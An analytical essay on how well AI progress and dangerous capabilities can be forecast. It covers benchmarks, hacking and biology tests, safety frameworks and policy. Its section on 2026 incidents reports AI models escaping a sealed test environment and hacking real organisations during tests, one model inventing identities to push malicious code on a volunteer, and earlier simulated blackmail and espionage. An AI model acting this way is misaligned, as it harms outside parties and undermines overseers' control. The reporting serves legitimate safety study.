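Early AI researchers often expected progress to come sooner than it did. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true, and the theorem also took far longer than ten.

The best recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July after more data came in. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

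METR's horizon grew faster than the seven-month trend predicted, but slower than *AI 2027* forecast, which expected growth to keep speeding up. If all forecasters had erred in the same direction, a simple correction would have fixed the error. Because they erred in both directions, the remaining uncertainty looks more like a wide spread centred near the outcome, at least among people who already expected fast progress.

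The evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress is strongest for general forecasters, superforecasters and surveyed researchers. The tendency appears in 2022, 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't reflect a single surprise counted many times. Much of it came from extending an old, slow trend after a faster one had appeared, or from assuming that a hard test would stay hard. Epoch AI found the second error among people who explained their low Cybench forecasts. Better methods could reduce both errors, but forecasters who correct for them can overshoot. For example, those who expected SWE-bench Verified scores to approach 90% had good reasons, including companies' attention to the test, but their forecasts were too high.

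### What experts expect now

Experts disagree by decades about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In the spring 2026 panel survey, AGI meant AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047 as the date.

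The *AI 2027* team expects something similar far sooner. In November 2026, it thought AI would probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Its members gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

The group changed its view mainly because of a report published five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from these figures that the speed-up due to AI was 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up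 that large by November. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The group's members moved their dates later during 2025, but in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Forecasters who always revise in the same direction could have anticipated the next revision, so revisions in both directions are a better sign. But revisions this large show that the evidence only weakly constrains these dates.

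Other specialists drew weaker conclusions from the same report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, came to expect AI to automate AI research much sooner, but only moderately changed the estimated chance that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that the report is evidence only about AI research, and that becoming superhuman in other fields may require data that AI companies can't collect quickly. The panel's experts answered six months before METR's report, so some of their disagreement with Lifland and colleagues may disappear when they next answer.

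## Can dangerous AI capabilities be foreseen?

Experts have been better at predicting which dangerous abilities AI models would gain than when they would gain them. Most experts surveyed in one study expected models to match leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems only after 2030, but a model did so within months. Forecasters greatly overestimated, however, how much AI would help beginners in a real laboratory. Nobody can yet tell whether forecasts of disasters are accurate.

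### Ability, behaviour and harm

A dangerous capability is an AI ability that could enable severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives deception, hacking and weapons design as examples, and warns that developers could unintentionally train models with such abilities.

A forecast of a benchmark score concerns only what a model can do, while a forecast of danger may also concern how the model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or does harmful things nobody asked for. Real-world harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, what skills and equipment they have, and how well others defend themselves. A model could know more virology than most virologists and still be of little use to a terrorist, either because it refuses to help or because the terrorist can't do laboratory work.

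Ability is the easiest of these to measure, but a test can miss it. Success shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main series of hacking tests to keep results comparable over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do. In longer exercises, performance was probably still improving at 100 million tokens.

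### Biology in tests and in the laboratory

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would reach certain abilities, and how each would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. One question was when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped write the test's 322 questions about practical laboratory problems.

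Most participants in the survey expected AI to match a top-performing team on the test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 could already do so by April 2025. Most of them were therefore wrong by at least five years about an event only months away. They may have had no trend to extrapolate, since the test's designers published the first results after the survey.

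A later survey found the opposite error. In mid-2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete three basic tasks in a biology laboratory. It assigned them at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, compared the results with forecasts from 77 people who had not seen them:

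| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups' results were as close as possible, five of 76 people succeeded without AI and four of 77 with it. The 95% interval for the effect of AI would then run from about −9 to +6 percentage points. The trial could have missed a small benefit, but the 15-point benefit that the median forecasts implied is very unlikely.

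The two surveys are compatible because the virology test and the trial measured different things. Answering a question about a failed experiment takes knowledge, while running the experiment also takes manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that AI could bring people with limited training up to expert level or beyond on biology tasks done at a computer. The laboratory trial also used models that are now more than a year old. After learning its results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to have a success rate with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected by assuming slow progress.

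Forecasts of harm are harder to judge. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. After AI did match them, Parry and colleagues surveyed a panel whose median estimate for 2028 was also 0.3%, falling to 0.2% once the panel had seen the trial's results. The two panels had different members and slightly different definitions of an epidemic, but the results suggest that people don't always raise their estimates when the condition they named comes true.

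Events are unlikely to settle which figure is right. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and 86% if it were 1.5%. It would take nearly 250 years without one for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to one.

### Hacking

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the company's Gemini 1.0 models could persuade and deceive people, hack, spread and sustain themselves, and reason about themselves. They found no strong dangerous abilities. They also asked professional forecasters when models would first score highly on these tests, and the median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability.

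Hacking ability seems to have arrived near the early end of that range. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by late 2025 models could complete half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI used different tasks from Google DeepMind, so this is only a rough check on the forecasts, and it doesn't cover the other abilities. The report also found that models had passed AISI's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions. Their success rate in simplified tests of copying themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

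AISI also measures time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. Two models tested that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, far exceeded both trends.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Extending the eight-month doubling trend gives 29 minutes by April 2026, and the 4.7-month trend gives 45 minutes. But Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, each of which would take a human expert at least eight hours. AISI could not calculate a reliable horizon because it had no tasks longer than 12 hours. Six tasks are also a small sample, and AISI had timed people on only some of them.

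AISI has had similar trouble building tests that last. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that a model must break into by completing a long series of steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

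Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the public version would not perform this way.

Long exercises are especially likely to produce surprises because a modest improvement at each step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. The same is true of answers that count only if every token is right. Counting completed steps, as AISI also does, gives earlier warning than counting completed attacks.

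The British government's forecasts of real-world hacking are too vague to score. In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assessed how AI would affect the cyber threat over the next two years, assuming no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI". It didn't say what would count as one, so it's unclear whether the reasoning models that arrived late that year broke the assumption. A later NCSC assessment judged it highly likely that AI tools would give more attackers the ability to break into systems by 2027. On the government's scale, "highly likely" means 80–90%, but the assessment gave no number of attackers or attacks to check the forecast against.

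### Estimating rare harmful answers

A popular model answers billions of questions, but its developers may test it on only a few thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use a small test to estimate how bad the worst case will be across far more questions.

A model's answers vary, so even a question that it normally refuses has some probability p of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measured p for every question in the test and kept the ten highest values. In a test of 1,000 questions, the highest value indicates what to expect from the worst question in 1,000, and the tenth highest what to expect from the worst in 100. The statistics of extreme values suggest that the worst p among n questions should follow

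−ln p = K × n^(−d)

Jones and colleagues fitted K and d to the ten values, then extended the curve to larger n.

Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst of 10,000 will get a harmful answer about 0.6% of the time, and the worst of a million about 5% of the time. Small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

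Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of their tests measured the probability of a particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than collecting thousands of answers to each question. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, but a few large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions.

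A more realistic test counted any answer that contained a key piece of the instructions as a success. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst question would get such an answer more than half the time.

The method assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as were asked in the test, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt. They extrapolated by less than a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 questions to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Developers must also know in advance which harmful answer to look for.

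### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. It later found a fourth. Each model was supposed to attack a simulated target, and Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

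AISI had deliberately given models internet access in its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, a model invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

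Developers had already seen this kind of behaviour. In earlier simulations, Anthropic had found that leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage. In September 2026 it blamed its incidents on the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It had described milder forms of both in earlier reports on its models. Anthropic also knew that flawed training tasks could teach models to cheat. In April it had paused changes to its training tasks for about a month to fix such flaws, and it suspects that these flaws contributed to the incidents.

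Anthropic had not foreseen how severe the behaviour would be or where it would occur. Its pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company had also begun a large effort to improve security that spring, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners. AISI made a similar mistake. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved.

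Even a large test might have missed the behaviour. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. If the risk had been the same in every run, a test of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of revealing it. But the rate in AISI's exercise was one run in 12, nearly 2,000 times as high. The two searches counted somewhat different things, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in circumstances. A method like Jones and colleagues' could not have predicted AISI's rate from Anthropic's runs, because it assumes that circumstances stay the same.

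The behaviour was easier to measure once researchers knew what to look for. When Anthropic simulated one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A better test could therefore have removed at least some of the original uncertainty. However, the newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently in a real system.

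### Has the warning come in time?

Large AI developers have safety frameworks that require stronger precautions once a model reaches a certain level of danger. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, which defines critical capability levels as "thresholds at which models may pose heightened risk without additional mitigation". The company relies on tests to warn it before a model reaches one. To leave time for preparation, the warning has to come at a lower level of ability than the threshold itself. If ability doubles every d months,

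months of warning = d × log₂(threshold / warning level)

A warning set at a quarter of the threshold gives two doublings' notice, which is 16 months at AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time for hacking and just over nine months at its February 2026 estimate. If a model jumps past both levels at once, there is no notice, and the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy was nearly that abrupt.

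Some warnings have come early enough. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached Google's alert level for hacking but not its critical level. That May, after the safety tests described in its *System Card* (2025), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against theft of the model and against its use for biological and other weapons, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude 4 You* that this was right, because a company that might soon need such safeguards needs them now. The precaution also made Anthropic's framework less dependent on an inconclusive test.

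The public had less warning about GPT-6.2 Astra. When OpenAI launched the model in mid-November 2026, the company rated its hacking ability "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's framework. AISI tested the model only days before launch and published its results two weeks after launch, when the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences immediately. OpenAI could add safeguards before release, but organisations that might be attacked learned about the model's abilities at about the same time as everyone else.

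Frameworks that mainly restrict a model's release would also have done little to prevent that summer's incidents, which happened during tests with the usual safeguards turned off. AISI now recommends that testers assume a capable model may exceed its instructions, and that they limit in advance what it can access.

Defenders get some extra time before similar abilities appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months in earlier measurements. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between March and June 2027.

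## What does the record imply for claims that AI progress cannot be predicted?

Forecasters in other fields have passed a large share of the limits that scientists declared, which is a reason not to be very sure that nobody will ever predict AI progress. But most of those limits stood for ten years or more, so the record gives little reason to expect much better AI forecasts within the next few years. Knowing how predictable AI is also doesn't settle what governments should do about it.

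### How large a discount?

Scientists confidently declared limits on forecasting, and later forecasters revised many of them. Someone who declares a new limit on no better evidence than those scientists had should therefore expect a similar chance of being wrong. This argument applies only to claims that something will stay unpredictable, not to claims that nobody can predict it today.

Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that nobody will ever be able to predict when AI will first run a profitable company unaided. Of the 18 declared limits in the four fields, 39% moved by a strict count and 61% by a lenient count that includes replaced targets. If the new claim is typical of the 18, the forecaster's confidence should fall to 61% by the strict count or 39% by the lenient one. The strict count suits a claim that nobody can predict the date, while the lenient count suits a claim that nobody can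 say anything useful, such as the chance that it will happen within five years.

It may seem wrong to throw away the forecaster's own evidence. But the earlier scientists had evidence too, and the revision shares already reflect how often it misled them. Only evidence better than theirs should raise the figure again:

new odds = odds from past cases × strength of the extra evidence

Eleven of the 18 limits did not move, so past cases give odds of 11 to 7 that a claimed limit is real. Getting back to 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes extra evidence that is about 12 times as likely if the limit is real as if it isn't, or about 30 times as likely by the lenient count. A proof whose assumptions clearly hold for AI could be strong enough. Three of the eight limits based on failed forecasts later moved, so a few years of bad forecasts are too weak.

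The result also depends on which past cases are comparable:

| Comparable cases | Number of limits | Confidence that the new limit will hold (strict) | Confidence (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four fields | 18 | 61% | 39% |
| All four, if revised limits were three times as likely to be noticed | 18 | 82% | 66% |
| Weather and climate | 7 | 43% | 29% |
| Economics and society | 6 | 67% | 33% |
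| Rare or one-off events | 5 | 100% | 60% |

The last group consists of large earthquakes, pandemics, the turning points of new epidemics, the course of COVID-19, and recessions. The claimed limits on predicting them all held, but five cases are too few for certainty. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which lowers the estimated chance that such a limit holds from 100% to 86%. Popper's claim about the growth of knowledge is the closest single precedent for claims about AI progress, but one precedent is weak evidence.

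People who are 95% sure of a date for human-level AI deserve the same skepticism as people who say AI progress cannot be predicted. In the four fields, failed claims of predictability were about as common as supposed limits on prediction that were later revised.

### How similar is AI to the four fields?

| | Known equations | Similar past cases | Causes measurable in advance | People respond to forecasts |
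|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes | Many | Mostly | Hardly |
| Large earthquakes | Partly | Few | No | No |
| The economy | No | Many for prices, few for recessions | Partly | Strongly |
| Epidemics | Partly | Many for flu, few for new diseases | Partly | Strongly |
| AI progress | No | Many small models, few large ones | Partly | Yes |

Forecasters of AI progress have nothing like the physical laws in a weather model. A scaling law is a curve that has fitted so far, and nobody can derive where it will stop fitting. Learning from data can partly make up for this. Neural networks trained on data helped extend the limits of prediction for El Niño and for forecasts based on past weather, but the atmosphere and ocean keep obeying the same laws.

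AI developers keep changing their methods, as they did when they began training models to reason. Even a change in how people use a model can affect its performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

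Forecasters also have few large models to learn from. According to the same edition, the computing for one leading training run costs about $500 million, and the next generation could cost $1–10 billion. No company is likely to train twenty copies at that price to see how much the results vary by chance.

Some of the uncertainty about AI progress comes from secrecy. Companies keep their training data and many test results private, and they have stronger models than the ones they release. Outsiders therefore face uncertainty that insiders don't. This uncertainty is clearly reducible, because a disclosure law could remove some of it.

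People can also change AI progress in response to forecasts. Companies may spend more if they expect rapid progress, and governments may restrict development if the forecasts alarm them. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that in late 2026 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next leading model by six weeks. Anthropic also asked Congress to consider a 60- to 90-day wait before much more capable models help improve their successors.

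Short delays would not make a forecast much less accurate. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the whole field stopped for six weeks, the horizon would end up 23% shorter than forecast. A 90-day stop would make it 43% shorter. Both errors are small compared with the fivefold error from extrapolating METR's older trend to November 2026. A ban lasting years would be harder to account for, because forecasters would have to predict political decisions as well as technical progress.

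The best argument for treating AI progress as predictable is that people can measure much of what goes into it, whereas seismologists have no comparable measure of how close a fault is to breaking. The computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Researchers are less sure how quickly algorithms improve, but one estimate is that the computing needed for the same performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. Together these rates imply that effective computing grows 10- to 30-fold a year, or 1,000- to 27,000-fold in three years. That range is wide, but forecasters know that it comes from uncertainty about algorithms.

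Developers can also test small models before they build large ones. Studying small earthquakes doesn't help predict large ones in the same way, because both seem to begin alike. On balance, forecasting scores on a familiar test a year ahead resembles the problems whose apparent limits on prediction were later extended, while forecasting the first appearance of an unfamiliar ability is more like predicting the next pandemic.

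### An ability that arrived roughly on schedule

One recent forecast extrapolated AI's own forecasting skill. ForecastBench scores AI models and superforecasters on questions about future events, and lower scores are better. When the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap in 15 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected November 2026.

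In July 2026 the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically level with the superforecasters. The first extrapolation had therefore predicted parity a few months too late, though parity came well within its interval.

The superforecasting company Good Judgment disputes the result in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. But a contest against current human opponents gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

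These results also bear on a 2025 prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that people were already close to the "irreducible error". They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this error isn't fixed, since better polls, for example, would lower it. Their prediction has held so far, because AI has matched trained people but not clearly surpassed them.

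We should not expect most abilities to arrive this predictably. ForecastBench had a score, a human benchmark and a steady trend before anyone made the extrapolation. Even so, the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who follows the field closely, misjudged AI's progress at forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says that a year earlier he had thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, and that AI is now close to human performance.

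### Would better forecasts come in time?

If a limit on forecasting takes 20 years to fall, the change comes too late for a decision due in three years. Among the limits that moved and have known dates, the median time was 13.5 years, and including the four targets that forecasters replaced does not change the median. None of the 18 limits is known to have moved within five years, and forecasters replaced only one target in that time, the course of COVID-19.

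With the small-sample correction used above, the chance that a new limit will move within five years is (0 + 1) / (18 + 2), or 5%. Someone who is 95% sure that nobody will learn to predict a certain ability in the next five years therefore doesn't need to discount that confidence, but the discount does apply to a claim that nobody ever will.

A limit declared in 2026 would be revised around 2040 if it lasted for the median delay. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, three people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario say they expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Narayanan, in his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, expects the transformative effects to take decades. If he is right, research could improve forecasting before the most important decisions, but on the *AI 2027* group's timeline, governments will have to make those decisions with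 roughly the forecasting methods they have now.

Researchers may overcome limits on prediction faster in AI than in other fields. Part of what Ganguli and colleagues declared unpredictable in 2022 became more predictable within four years, and AI researchers can train new small models whenever they like, whereas climate scientists have to wait years for the next El Niño.

But evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* projected that, if the trend continued, AI could complete tasks lasting several hours with 80% reliability by 2027. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours that May. The series had already begun to include updates between editions because one edition a year was not enough, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

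### Rates, ranges and thresholds

Forecasters in other fields often made progress by giving up on predicting single events. Seismologists forecast how many earthquakes to expect, and economists estimate the chance of a recession. AI forecasters could similarly estimate what share of training runs will produce a given ability, or how many serious incidents will occur in a year.

The rate of AI incidents is hard to forecast if nobody counts them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the main public database of AI incidents relies on news stories, which cover an unrepresentative selection. They recommend that governments require companies to report such incidents. These reports would help forecasters as well as regulators.

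Some forecasters also give ranges instead of dates. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has described four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the third, AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month. The OECD called all four plausible but didn't give them probabilities, so nobody can score them properly. Still, progress in 2026 has ruled out a version of the first scenario in which gains stop at the end of 2025.

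In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests reporting how much evidence there is for and against an outcome, instead of a single probability. For example, someone who has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, knows that between one and four of its six sides have stars. Their "Belief" in rolling a star is therefore 1/6, and its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If they assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones they have seen, the probability is 1/3.

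The method can be used to distinguish between two experts who both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 25%. One may do so because a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe and three-quarters points the other way. The other may have almost no evidence, and assign 0.1% to catastrophe, 0.3% to no catastrophe and the rest to ignorance. Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance, which implies that much of it could in principle be reduced. But the second expert's range for the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% to 99.7%, which is of little help in choosing a policy.

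Thresholds, like those in AI developers' safety frameworks, avoid the need to predict a date, but they still depend on good tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

### Are risk estimates too unreliable to guide policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. It considers three ways to justify such an estimate. Forecasters could count similar past events, but there are none. They could calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. Or they could rely on judgement,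 which gives very different answers. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Early data on AI accidents would not fill the gap. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction. But that trend would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

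Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't justify these estimates. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives less than 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which is better.

A better test would need far fewer questions. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 are enough. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. A tournament could therefore show who exaggerates ordinary rare risks. The harder objection to answer is that it could not show that this skill carries over to estimating the risk of human extinction.

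How reliable an estimate has to be depends on the decision. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, it is worth taking on average when

p > C / L

A precaution passes this test at both of the tournament's medians if it costs a thousandth of the loss, only at the experts' median if it costs a hundredth, and at neither if it costs a tenth. Forecasters whose estimates differ eightfold can therefore still agree about very cheap and very expensive measures. The formula is no longer useful if people treat extinction as an infinite loss, because it then justifies any cost to avoid even the smallest risk. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly warn against treating extinction this way, and they think even the superforecasters' figure may be far too high.

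Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development and should prefer policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, replied there that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in their claim that restrictions would increase it. They answered that anyone who wants to limit people's freedom has to justify it first. That is a principle about legitimate government, and it doesn't follow from the poor quality of the forecasts.

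Their 2025 essay accepts that uncertainty can be reduced, though not eliminated, and recommends "no regret" measures such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. It also favours wide access to AI, though it admits this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, rejects the underlying priorities and argues against giving risks a low priority because they seem speculative or distant. If some abilities can arrive with only months of warning, preparations that take years have to begin while the risk still looks speculative.

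### Does uncertainty call for precaution?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, arguing that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing action against serious and irreversible harm.

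The precautionary principle is a good answer to anyone who demands proof of danger before acting, but it needs a minimum probability. Without one, governments would have to prepare for every imaginable harm, including an alien invasion. Deep uncertainty makes it hard to know whether a risk is above the minimum. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for proposals to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer, and it also arises for catastrophic risks. If a risk's probability is estimated at somewhere between 0.01% and 10%, we can't tell whether it meets a 1% minimum.

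Precautions can also cause harm. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might stop some attackers, but it could also deprive defenders of tools and leave many services dependent on the same few models. The case for precaution is therefore strongest for measures that have small downsides or are easy to undo.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" without recommending a policy. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 2026 edition says researchers can't reliably predict when specific abilities will appear and don't yet know whether new methods will change this. This claim is about current forecasting, so past revisions to supposed limits on prediction aren't evidence against it.

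Policymakers risk acting too early or waiting too long, and the severity of this dilemma depends on how hard each mistake is to correct. A law that expires after a year unless legislators renew it limits the damage from acting too early. Incident reporting and access for outside testers limit the damage from waiting, because they produce evidence in the meantime. Neither approach helps much against a harm that is both sudden and irreversible.

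The 60-to-90-day wait that Anthropic proposed to Congress would be fairly easy to reverse, but it may be too short to learn much. AISI spent five months just building its hardest hacking exercise.
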